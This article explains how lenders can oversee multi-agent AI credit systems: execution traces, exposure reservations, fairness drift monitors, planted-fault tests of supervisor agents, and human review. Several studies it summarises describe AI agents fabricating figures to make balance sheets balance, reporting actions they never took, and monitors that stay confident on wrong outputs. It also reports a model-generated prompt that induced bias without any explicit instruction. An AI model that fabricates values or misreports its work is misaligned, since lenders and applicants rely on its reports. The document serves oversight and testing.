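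Han's paper is a single-author preprint, and its agent tests used 32 cases at a time and mostly small models. A lender with two subordinate agents and a supervisor should not expect its system to behave like a fifty-agent chain. It can still use the differentiation score as a simple warning sign, by checking whether its system gives nearly every applicant the same answer.

### What a useful execution trace must hold

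Han recommends that lenders store the model's settings, the exact tool responses, the messages between agents, the policy thresholds in force and, where possible, the model itself. The experiments on retrieved cases and written reasoning suggest additions to this list. The table applies the full list to the $400,000 loan.

| What to store | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|
| Every document the agents read, with its date and version | Whether the $310,000 came from the management accounts |
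| Each tool call, its full response and whether it worked | Whether the exposure estimator searched for affiliates, and whether the search failed |
| Past cases and policy passages that the software retrieved | Whether an agent saw an earlier refusal before it made its recommendation |
| The original messages between agents, including replaced versions | Where the affiliate or the source of a figure dropped out |
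| The order in which agents ran and what each could see | Whether the supervisor calculated its own ratio before it read the reports |
| Model versions, prompts, temperature and random seed | Whether a later rerun uses the same system |
| The policy limits and rules in force that day | Whether the limit was $1.5 million when the lender decided |
| The result of every fixed check and the final saved verdict | That the loan failed on both exposure and coverage |
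| Any override or approval, with the person's name and reason | Who made the decision and on what grounds |

The trace should separate calculated results, policy text and generated prose, as the CredWise prototype does, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake an agent's summary for the evidence behind it. It should also include the agent's written reasoning, which can help a reviewer find where an error entered but doesn't prove what caused the verdict.

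With a complete trace, a person can follow what happened even if the provider has retired the model. But testing whether a stated reason was faithful requires running a working copy of the same version of the agent on altered files. A lender that depends on a provider's model should run those tests while the version is still available. If the provider will not release the model or the settings needed for a rerun, Han advises giving the agent less authority or running a model locally.

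## What can go wrong across many loans when every single check passes?

A supervisor that reviews one file at a time can check each loan correctly and still miss problems that appear only across many loans. The lender could exceed a portfolio limit, or refuse one group of borrowers more often than an equally creditworthy group.

### Two loans approved at once

Suppose a group of companies owes a lender $1.0 million in total, and the lender's limit for the group is $1.5 million. Two of the companies apply for $300,000 each on the same morning, and two copies of the supervisor review the applications. Both copies look up the ownership record and find every connected company.

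| Time | Without reservation | With reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | First file shows $1.3 million and passes | Software reserves $300,000, and the first file passes at $1.3 million |
| 10:05 | Second file shows $1.3 million and passes | Second file shows $1.6 million and goes to a person |
| 14:00 | Lender approves both, for a total of $1.6 million | Lender approves the first, for a total of $1.3 million |

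Without reservation, both checks are correct when they run, because neither loan exists yet. Reservation solves the problem by counting a loan against the limit as soon as its check starts. The software has to read the total and record the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both copies could read $1.0 million before either records anything. It also has to reserve against the whole group, since a reservation against one company wouldn't affect the other's file.

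If the lender approves the loan, the reservation becomes ordinary exposure. If the lender refuses it or the applicant withdraws, the software releases the money. When a supervisor returns a file for correction, the resubmitted file should keep its original reservation. A second reservation would count the same $300,000 twice and show a false total of $1.6 million.

Reserving room for a weak application can leave too little for a better one. While the first file is under review, the second company can borrow only $200,000. A lender could instead prevent the breach by repeating the limit check at approval and recording the new loan in the same step, but the second company might then learn only at the end that there is no room for its loan.

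### A penalty for thin credit files

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, describe a broader version of this problem in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They argue that a lender as a whole can be non-compliant even when each of its agents passes its checks. In one of their six types of failure, valid permissions combine into an action that nobody authorised, much like the two approvals above. Their main example is about fairness.

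They imagine two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has thin credit files, perhaps because its members have borrowed little before, so the lender is less certain about them. Each agent deducts a penalty for that uncertainty:

Score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty + random error

λ sets how heavily the agent penalises uncertainty, and the agent approves anyone whose score reaches a cut-off. The table leaves out the random error and uses illustrative values of 0.3 for λ and 0.35 for the cut-off.

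| | Thick file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated creditworthiness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Penalty | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| Score | 0.41 | 0.305 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The local check tests whether two applicants with the same score get the same decision. Every agent passes it on every file, yet the group with thin credit histories gets fewer approvals. This counterexample proves that passing local checks doesn't guarantee an acceptable overall result, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

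The proof also holds for a single agent. The check fails because it takes the scores as given, so adding supervisors that run the same check would not help.

A very high estimate based on little evidence is more likely to be too high by chance, so some caution about high estimates is justified. But if the average applicant scores 0.50, an estimate of 0.50 is as likely to be too low as too high, and the penalty still turns an approval into a refusal.

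### What the Santander simulation assumes

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then simulated 200 agents over 400 steps and repeated the run with 20 random seeds. The agents were simple formulas, not language models. Under local checks alone, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points with no local violations.

In a second version, a monitor measured the gap directly. Whenever the gap exceeded 0.05, the software reduced the authority of the top tenth of agents and applied a correction proportional to the excess. The gap stayed at about 0.052.

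Both results follow from the simulation's design. The penalty weight started at about 0.3, and its updates came from a distribution centred on 0.012 and almost entirely above zero, so the penalty was bound to grow. The monitor had immediate access to the true gap and could immediately push it back down. A real lender would have to estimate the gap from a limited number of decisions, often without knowing each applicant's group. The simulation also left out the business cost of the corrections.

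It therefore illustrates how a shared rule can widen a gap while every local check passes, but its figures don't measure the gap at any real bank. The researchers acknowledge this and add that a bank testing its own controls has an incentive to find that they work.

### Detecting drift before a violation

The Santander researchers also propose a measure of whether a system's decisions have changed, which they call M₂. It compares the mix of decisions the lender expected with the mix it observes:

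M₂ = 1 − D ÷ log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap, so M₂ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Suppose a lender expects its agents to approve 50% of applications, refer 30% to a person and refuse 20%. One month they approve 30%, refer 50% and refuse 20%. M₂ falls only to about 0.96, even though one application in five has moved from approval to referral. Because M₂ can stay close to 1 even after a large change, a lender has to set the alarm level from its own past data.

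To test M₂, the researchers simulated 200 episodes, half with drift and half without. The agents could take eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. Once drift began, the mix of permitted actions changed for 70 steps before the prohibited action became more common. A violation occurred when the prohibited action reached 10% of decisions. M₂ warned of the violation a median of 65 steps ahead, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers set both monitors to raise false alarms in no more than 5% of the episodes without drift.

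M₂ has a head start because the researchers placed 70 steps of harmless change before the harmful one. If agents went straight to the prohibited action, that head start would be much smaller. Harmless changes, such as a seasonal rise in applications from farms, can also trigger M₂.

M₂ can miss a serious change too. A lender might receive equal numbers of applications from men and women and approve half of each. If it then shifts to approving 60% of the men and 40% of the women, its overall approval rate stays at 50% and M₂ stays at 1, unless the lender calculates M₂ separately for each group. M₂ is better at detecting a gradual shift towards giving everyone the same verdict, as in some of Han's long chains of agents.

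### Group gaps in language-model decisions

Experiments with language models have found gaps between groups in some lending tasks but not in others. These experiments usually change only the applicant's race or name, and *MASCA* did the same with gender.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When given a full financial profile, the models quoted Black applicants interest rates averaging 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher. On the average loan of $285,000, the largest gap would cost about $900 a year. When the prompt named a historically Black university instead of stating the applicant's race, the gaps shrank to between 0.01 and 0.16 points. These models were current in July 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

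A later experiment, reported in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names associated with Black or white Americans. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3, approved both groups at the same rate but still represented the two sets of names differently in its internal calculations. When the researchers amplified that difference at a sensitive stage of those calculations, they could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction, with little effect in the other. They also had another language model adjust the prompt, and it found wording that contained no instruction to discriminate but produced strong bias against Black applicants. A lender should therefore repeat its fairness tests whenever it changes a prompt or retrains a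 model.

Names can also affect what an agent believes about an applicant. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work of mortgage loan officers and found systematic bias in how foreign the models judged applicants with non-English names to be. An agent with this bias might ask some citizens for immigration documents, even if it eventually approves their loans.

Some apparent gaps are only noise. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names that suggested six combinations of race and gender. Across 7,909 decisions, the only consistent group effects were small ones in hiring, where names suggesting white men scored lowest. The researchers also found a mistake in an earlier draft, which compared the range across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs and treated a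 ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. The highest and lowest of six random scores are, on average, further apart than two random scores, so chance alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25. A lender that compares its best- and worst-treated groups needs to make the same correction.

A team of agents can be more biased than its members, so a lender has to test the whole system and not just each agent separately. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had teams of three models discuss German borrowers and agree on a verdict. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between men and women. A team's gap was typically about 8% smaller than a member's, but in one comparison in twenty it was at least 45% larger. Some of these increases may be less serious than they sound, since a tiny gap can double and still be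 tiny. The researchers, who work at Visa, could not predict a team's bias from its members' bias.

### Equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment

A system can approve groups of applicants at similar rates and still treat them differently before it decides. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied committees of hiring agents and recorded more than 311,000 evaluations. The agents made more sceptical requests for investigation when a résumé showed a career gap, even where hiring rates barely differed. Giving the agents new instructions based on these findings cut the researchers' overall measure of unfairness by 72.3% and changed the hiring rate by less than two percentage points.

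The equivalent in lending would be a supervisor that returns or escalates one group's files more often. Those applicants might wait longer and have to provide more documents. The lender would not see this in approval rates, but can find it by comparing return and escalation rates across groups.

Group averages can also hide arbitrary decisions about individuals. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite each of 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and incomes. Three AI systems then decided what remedy to offer. The share of complaints that received a monetary remedy differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups. But the decision on whether to pay differed between two versions of the same complaint in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. A few rewrites may have changed the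 facts, but the differences persisted among those that passed an independent check.

Rewriting every complaint in one plain style removed most of the education and income gaps in one system, GPT-4o-mini, but did not make individual decisions more stable. A lender therefore needs separate tests for the two problems. It can compare approval rates across groups to find gaps, and rerun reworded copies of the same application to find instability.

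### Which monitors need data on the whole portfolio?

A simple portfolio monitor compares approval rates among applicants with similar finances. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) does this with US mortgage data, dividing one group's approval rate by another's and treating a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. The paper attributes this threshold to fair-lending law, but Morla and colleagues associate it with US employment guidelines. The threshold is also lenient, since approval rates of 80% and 66% pass with a ratio of 0.825, although the gap of 14 percentage points is almost three times the limit in the Santander simulation. This comparison doesn't settle whether such a gap is unlawful.

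A lender also needs enough applications for the comparison to be reliable. If the approval rate is about 60% and each group has 100 applicants, the gap between their approval rates will typically vary by about seven percentage points by chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it will vary by about two. A small business lender may have to combine several years of decisions, during which its agents and policies will probably have changed.

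Checking whether a lender judged risk correctly requires repayment records, because approval rates can't show it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. The platform's model, like most in the industry, did not use race or gender. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, who therefore got relatively favourable prices. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors, but lenders leave them out because of fair-lending law. The supervisor would also have difficulty catching these errors, because a new application doesn't show whether the borrower will repay.

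Applicants may notice a pattern before the lender does. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes pooling reports from people who believe they were treated unfairly. It uses mortgage data to examine whether such reports could identify groups that have high refusal rates despite manageable debts.

The table separates checks that a supervisor can run during the review of one file from those that need data on many applicants.

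| What the lender wants to find | Data needed | Possible while reviewing one file? |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous loans that exceed a group limit | Existing loans and current reservations | Yes, with access to a shared record |
| A decision that changes with the applicant's name or gender | Altered copies of the application | Yes |
| Too much lending to one industry | All loans and reservations in that industry | Yes, if the lender keeps a running total |
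| Different approval rates for similar applicants | Finances, group and decision for many applicants | No |
| Extra scrutiny of one group | Returns and escalations across many files | No |
| A change in the overall mix of decisions | Recent decisions and an expected mix | No |
| Wrong risk estimates for one group | Repayment records, often over several years | No |

A check's timing matters as well as its data. A lender can correct a widening approval gap after a few hundred decisions, but it can't easily take back a loan it has paid out. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible, although their proof assumes that no review can intercept the harmful action. Limit checks should therefore run before approval. Monitors of group outcomes can run afterwards, as long as someone has the authority to restrict or stop the agents when one raises an alarm.

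To solve the data problem, a lender can have a separate monitor hold each applicant's race and gender and report only the totals to the people responsible for the system. The lender shouldn't show these details to the supervisor.

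## How is a supervisor tested, and which cases should go to a person?

A lender can test a supervisor by planting known faults in loan files and counting how many the supervisor flags. The results show which kinds of file still need a person, and a missed fault could cost more when the loan is large or hard to reverse. The planted-fault tests described here used medical records, insurance data and financial documents, so their catch rates may not apply to lending. Some of the experiments on human reviewers did involve bankers and loan officers.

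### Planting faults in files with known answers

The lender starts with closed files for which experienced analysts have worked out the correct figures and policy results. It copies each file, plants one fault in the copy and has the supervisor review the two versions separately. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used this design on AI agents that order tests and drugs in simulated patient records. Ghafouri planted 416 faults of eight types and had six language models judge the faulty and correct versions.

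For the $400,000 loan, a tester could plant the following faults:

| Fault | Planted change | What the supervisor should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The risk checker reports earnings of $290,000 and a ratio of 1.32 | The audited accounts show $260,000 |
| Missing affiliate | The exposure report omits the sister company's $300,000 credit line | The ownership record and loan system include it |
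| Stale document | The risk checker uses the previous year's audited accounts | The lender holds newer ones |
| Unsupported reason | The recommendation cites a five-year contract with the firm's main customer | No document mentions such a contract |
| Failed search | The ownership database returns an empty list and no error | The search did not work |

A planted fault has to be consistent with the rest of the report. If the tester raised the earnings but left the ratio at 1.18, a simple recalculation would expose the fault, and the supervisor would seem better at catching faults than it is.

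The size of the fault matters too. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that analysed company filings. Models without access to the filings flagged 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages, which often looked implausible, but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, most of which were off by 15% to 40%. A much smaller error can matter to a lender. Raising the firm's earnings by 6%, from $260,000 to $276,000, is enough to lift its coverage ratio above 1.25.

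Real failures are a good source of further faults to plant in tests. *FinVerify* (2026) describes an agent that compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests agents with tools that return conflicting values or answer a different question from the one asked. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), agents often made balance sheets balance by inventing implausible values, so some planted faults should pass every fixed check.

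Files without faults need to be chosen as carefully as the faulty ones. Ghafouri included harmless edits, such as a trailing zero on a number, to see whether the judges reacted even to changes that didn't matter. The test in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) included sound data whose statistics resembled those of the faulty batches. A lender could similarly include a file without faults from a farm with seasonal income.

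The test files should also be as long as real ones. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. As the documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words, the models' F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, fell from 40% to 17%. The best model they tested was GPT-4o, so current models should score higher, but a test on short extracts could still overstate a supervisor's accuracy.

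### Scoring each type of fault

A supervisor that flags every file catches every fault, so the catch rate means little by itself. Ghafouri subtracts the false-alarm rate:

Discrimination = catch rate − false-alarm rate

When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. On faults that left the answer unchanged, they flagged faulty and correct runs about equally often (a discrimination score of −0.01). When they also saw the full record of the agent's actions and the data it received, their discrimination across all faults was 0.75. A supervisor that sees only a recommendation to approve has similar difficulty detecting that an agent skipped an ownership search.

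The results by type show why a lender shouldn't rely on an average:

| Planted fault | Caught by fixed checks | Caught by a majority of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored test result | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not taken | 100% | 90% |
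| Wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 71% | 87% |

Together, the fixed checks and the majority vote caught 97%. The fixed checks found no wrong codes because each planted code was valid for something else. The models did worst on misreported values, even when they were given the correct value. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that had passed a run as safe, and in nine of them the model had identified a value that contradicted the record. A lender could have its supervisor list every mismatch in a separate field and let ordinary code decide whether to stop the file.

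A test of a supervisor should follow each fault through to the final recommendation, because a warning is useful only if it changes the result. Singh and Pawar's software intercepted wrong figures passed between agents and attached corrections. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but didn't use the right one, which left a gap.

Test results also need adjusting for how common faults are in real files. Suppose a supervisor catches 70% of faulty files and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In a test where half the files are faulty, seven of every eight warnings are correct. If only 1% of real files are faulty, about one in fifteen is correct. For Ghafouri's strongest judge, 25% of warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

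### What to compare the supervisor with

A high catch rate does not show that a supervisor is worth its cost, because something simpler might do as well. The lender should run three alternatives on the same files:

| Alternative | What the lender changes | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks alone | Removes the language-model review | What the model's judgement adds |
| One agent with the same budget | Gives one agent all the documents, tools and tokens that the whole team used, including tokens for checking its own work | What dividing and supervising the work adds |
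| A different model family | Changes only the supervisor's model | Whether the original supervisor misses faults that another model would catch |

Ghafouri's results support the first comparison, but they can't show how many false alarms the fixed checks would raise on ordinary work. Ghafouri used those checks to select the correct runs, so every correct run in the study had already passed them.

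An equal-budget comparison is harder to find. In the nearest result, Ghafouri's six judges combined had a discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best judge alone. The gain was small because the judges' errors largely overlapped. Ghafouri did not test whether the best judge would have improved as much with six attempts.

Every alternative reviews the same files, so the files on which two alternatives disagree show which is better. Suppose the supervisor catches 30 faults that the fixed checks miss, and the checks catch 15 that the supervisor misses. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The supervisor is probably better, but the lender should keep the fixed checks too, because the supervisor alone would miss those 15 faults.

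### How many faults to plant

A supervisor that catches every planted fault may still have a high miss rate if the test is small. If it misses a share m of one type of fault, the chance that it catches all n planted examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives a simple rule:

Highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence

A supervisor that catches all 30 faults in a test could still have a miss rate of about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 faults of the same type with no misses, because a supervisor that misses 1% of them would catch all 300 just under 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If it misses one, the test needs about 475 faults. To test the first four faults in the $400,000 example, the lender would need about 1,200 faulty files, 300 for each fault, and a set of sound ones. With 300 sound files, a measured false-alarm rate of 10% would be accurate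 to within about 3.4 percentage points.

Five of Ghafouri's six judges missed none of the 12 most dangerous faults, and the sixth, MedGemma, missed four. By this rule, each of the five could still miss up to about a quarter of such faults.

The rule assumes that the faults are independent. Three hundred versions of the same missing affiliate in ten companies' files provide much less evidence than 300 faults in different companies' files. The rule also covers only faults like the planted ones, so a supervisor that catches every deleted credit line may still miss other omissions.

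### Why repayment data cannot settle the matter

Waiting to see which borrowers repay tests only the supervisor's approvals, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of them default. Of the 200 it refused, 20 might have defaulted, or 120. The lender's records would be the same in either case, but most of the supervisor's refusals would be mistakes in the first case and correct in the second.

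A consumer lender could fill part of this gap by approving a small random share of the applicants just below its cut-off. This costs money, and the lender can't do this for loans that would break a legal limit. Data from refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere are less useful, because another lender had some reason to accept them.

Repayment is also a poor test of whether a file was correct. The $400,000 loan breaches two policy limits, but its estimated probability of default is only 2%, so it will probably be repaid. If the supervisor missed both breaches, its approval would most likely still look sound after the loan was repaid.

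The wait for results is especially long with business loans. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes defaults in commercial lending as extremely rare and notes that banks typically renegotiate loans individually, which makes outcomes less clear. Telling a 2% default rate from a 3% one would usually take about 3,800 loans in each group. By the time a lender had that many results, it would probably have replaced the supervisor's model.

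### Retesting after a change

Changing only the model can substantially change the catch rate. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) tested the same insurance workflow on three small models, with 20 altered datasets for each. The agents detected the problem in 9 datasets with Llama 2 7B, 13 with Llama 3.1 8B and 18 with Qwen2.5 7B. With so few datasets, the gap between 9 and 13 could be chance, but the gap between 9 and 18 is unlikely to be. Some of the alterations were mild, such as adding 5% more rows.

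A specialised model can do worse than a general one. In Ghafouri's test, MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with medical training, let through four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while Gemma 3 let through none. A lender should expect to retest its supervisor in full when it switches to a finance-trained model or adopts a new prompt, tool or policy.

The lender should adjust the prompts on one set of files and run the final test on another. Otherwise, the supervisor may score well only because someone tuned it to the test files. The lender should also run some files more than once, because verdicts can change between runs. Ghafouri's judges gave the same verdict on a repeat in 93.4% of cases.

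### Turning the results into an escalation rule

The first part of the rule for sending cases to a person depends on how well the supervisor catches each type of error in testing. If it catches nearly all wrong figures but only a third of unsupported reasons, a person should see any file whose approval depends on a reason that no fixed check can confirm. A person should also see the files that the fixed checks already escalate and those for which the law requires one.

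For the remaining files, the lender can compare the value of a review with its cost:

Value of review = chance of a fault × chance the reviewer finds it × cost of the fault

In the earlier four-step example, 7.1% of the files that pass the supervisor are still faulty. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of those faults, each fault adds 1% of the loan to the expected loss, and a 15-minute review costs $20. Reviewing a $10,000 loan is worth about $4, and reviewing a $400,000 loan about $170. The break-even point is a loan of about $47,000. If a better system left faults in only 1% of the files it passed, the break-even point would rise to about $333,000.

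The threshold should apply to the whole group's borrowing. Otherwise, two connected companies could each borrow $45,000 and avoid review.

Whether a decision can be reversed matters as well as the money involved. A lender can easily withdraw a request for another document, but not a loan it has paid out. A refused firm can apply again, but by then it may have lost the building it wanted to buy. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list loan size and reversibility among the factors that should limit an agent's authority, and they advise against letting a low score on one risk offset a high score on another. So a small loan that breaks a legal limit should still go to a person.

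*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly suggests that people approve each case that exceeds a certain value or involves vulnerable groups, and otherwise monitor the system and step in when needed. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) adds that a bank has to establish who can intervene.

### Can a monitor measure uncertainty?

Custers and Aslansefat's insurance workflow included a monitor that estimates whether a run has succeeded. Four agents prepared data, built a model of claims, reviewed the work and explained it. The monitor used the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens it writes:

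q = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L]

Here p₁ to p_L are the probabilities of the L tokens in an agent's response, and q is a kind of average that doesn't fall just because a response is long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a q of about 0.80. A fluent but wrong response can have a high q, so a calibration step uses earlier runs to convert q into an estimated chance that the agent did its task correctly.

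A Bayesian network then combines the estimates. It is a graph of which steps depend on which, with a probability table for each step. In the last table, the workflow has a 99% chance of success if the model, its review and its explanation are all sound, and 1% otherwise.

Suppose the data extracted from a loan file has a 95% chance of being right and, if it is, the risk checker and exposure estimator each have a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 77%. If a blurred scan cuts the extraction's chance to 60%, the overall chance falls to 49%. A lender could send any file below, say, 70% to a person. In one of the insurance runs, most steps were at about 80% but the whole workflow was at 55%.

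The researchers tested the monitor by varying the models' temperature. The monitor estimated an 87.1% chance of success when all agents ran at a low temperature, 59.2% at the default and 42.8% when one agent ran at a high temperature. These are not observed success rates. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words, so the estimate would tend to fall even if the work were equally good.

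The altered datasets were a better test, and the monitor did badly on it:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated certainty, original data | 0.735 | 0.551 | 0.601 |
| Estimated certainty, altered data | 0.734 | 0.557 | 0.583 |
| Altered datasets detected | 45% | 65% | 90% |

The paper's tables label these scores "uncertainty", but in its text a higher score means more certainty. Certainty barely changed when the data were altered, and it was highest for the model that detected the fewest problems. With Qwen, heavy errors in the recorded number of claims gave a score of 0.607, slightly above the average for the original data. Custers and Aslansefat say the monitor tracks uncertainty but doesn't prove that an output is correct. A lender could use it to send extra files to a person, but files with high scores should still go through every other check.

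*Confidently Wrong* (2026) also found that when a model is confident about a financial question, its output gives little sign of its errors.

Sending uncertain cases to a person can also burden some applicants more than others, because a model is less certain about applicants with little credit history. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a good loan officer may know something the data lack and approve a sound borrower whom the model would have refused, while a prejudiced one may refuse a borrower whom the model would have approved. The paper argues that lenders should not expect such overrides to help under-represented groups by default, since nobody can reliably identify the good decision-makers in advance.

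### How many reviewers it takes

The supervisor in the four-step example flags 21.1% of files. For a lender with 1,000 files a day, at 15 minutes each:

211 files × 15 minutes = 3,165 minutes, or about 53 hours

That is about seven full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. If each file needs 45 minutes, the lender needs 21 reviewers. With only seven, they can spend about a third of that time on each file.

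About 130 of the 211 flagged files are faulty, but another 56 faulty files pass the supervisor and never reach a reviewer. The lender can estimate how many faulty files pass by having reviewers check a random sample of the files that passed. Checking thirty files a day would require one more reviewer and find about two faulty ones.

Improving the subordinate agents reduces the reviewers' workload less than expected. If only 1% of files were faulty, the same supervisor would still flag 106 files a day, about 99 of which would be sound. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop looking carefully, in which case lowering the false-alarm rate would help more than raising the catch rate.

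### How well people catch errors

These calculations assume that people find the faults in the files they receive, but people often miss them. In He and colleagues' test on financial documents, human readers found 61% of general errors, such as impossible dates, and about 44% of errors that required reasoning across the document. GPT-4o found 79% and 57%, respectively. However, about 84% of the human readers' warnings were correct, compared with 28% to 43% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had generated and screened the planted errors, which may have affected its score.

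If reviewers recognised only half of the 130 faulty files that the supervisor flags, about 12% of all files would still be faulty, compared with 5.6% if they recognised all 130. A warning that gives the exact figure and source in dispute should make a fault easier to find than it was for the readers in He and colleagues' study.

People can also rely too much on a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had automation and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. In another, dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

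The opposite problem appears in lending. *Managers versus Machines* cites research by Carter and Hersh in which most managers at a large bank did not change their beliefs about loans after seeing an algorithm's predictions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a laboratory study in which people changed only 7% of their predictions after getting an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

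*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between two applicants at a time, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told participants which one was advising them. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. They followed the advice only slightly more often than chance, although most would have earned more by always following it.

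The biased advice still affected the outcome. Participants without AI tended to favour women, and those with the biased system favoured men. The experiment was a laboratory game with stakes of only a few euros, so bank staff might behave differently at work. But the result suggests that telling reviewers about a system's bias is not enough to protect applicants from it.

Reviewers also have biases. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) showed 720 loan officers in Egypt past small-business loan applications with randomised applicant names. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a male name. The gap was concentrated in weak applications, including those for loans that later defaulted.

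There is less evidence on lost skill. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent. FinBox, a lending-software vendor, cites a study of an accounting firm where automation eroded staff competence so gradually that nobody noticed. Neither source measures the effect on credit analysts. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) describes a registered randomised trial that gives some bank loan officers an AI assistant. The trial was due to end in September 2026 and may show when officers follow good advice and ignore bad advice.

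### Is human review more than a formality?

A person can do things that a supervisor with no lending authority cannot, such as offer the firm $300,000 instead of $400,000 or approve a documented exception. The person may also know things that are not in the file. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives final authority over loans to an officer who can consider a recent job change or temporary hardship. HIIG, a German research institute that studied consumer lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. If the decision turns out badly, a named officer can explain it and answer for it.

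Human involvement may also make advice more persuasive without making it worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over an AI's investment advice did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice than advice from the AI alone.

Critics reply that the signature is often a weak safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are bad at judging an algorithm's output, and that giving them real discretion can add inconsistency and bias. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a study of small-business lending, lists loan officers' personal connections and pressure to meet targets as possible reasons why human intervention might not help. It also suggests that an officer's local knowledge adds less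 to a model that already uses 20,000 variables.

How much a human review adds can depend on what the officer does. An officer who telephones the firm's main customer adds evidence that no agent had, but one who spends three minutes reading the supervisor's summary has the same information as the supervisor and less time to use it. Quick reviews based only on the summary most need testing.

### Keeping reviewers alert

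Encouraging reviewers to disagree with the AI has the most direct evidence from lending. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Reviewers also need to know when to disagree. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

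A lender can also ask reviewers to judge a file before they see the recommendation, just as it can have the supervisor assess the file before reading the other agents' reports. FinBox recommends this kind of pause to keep skills sharp, but offers no measurements. The pause takes time, so a lender might reserve it for large loans and a random sample of smaller ones.

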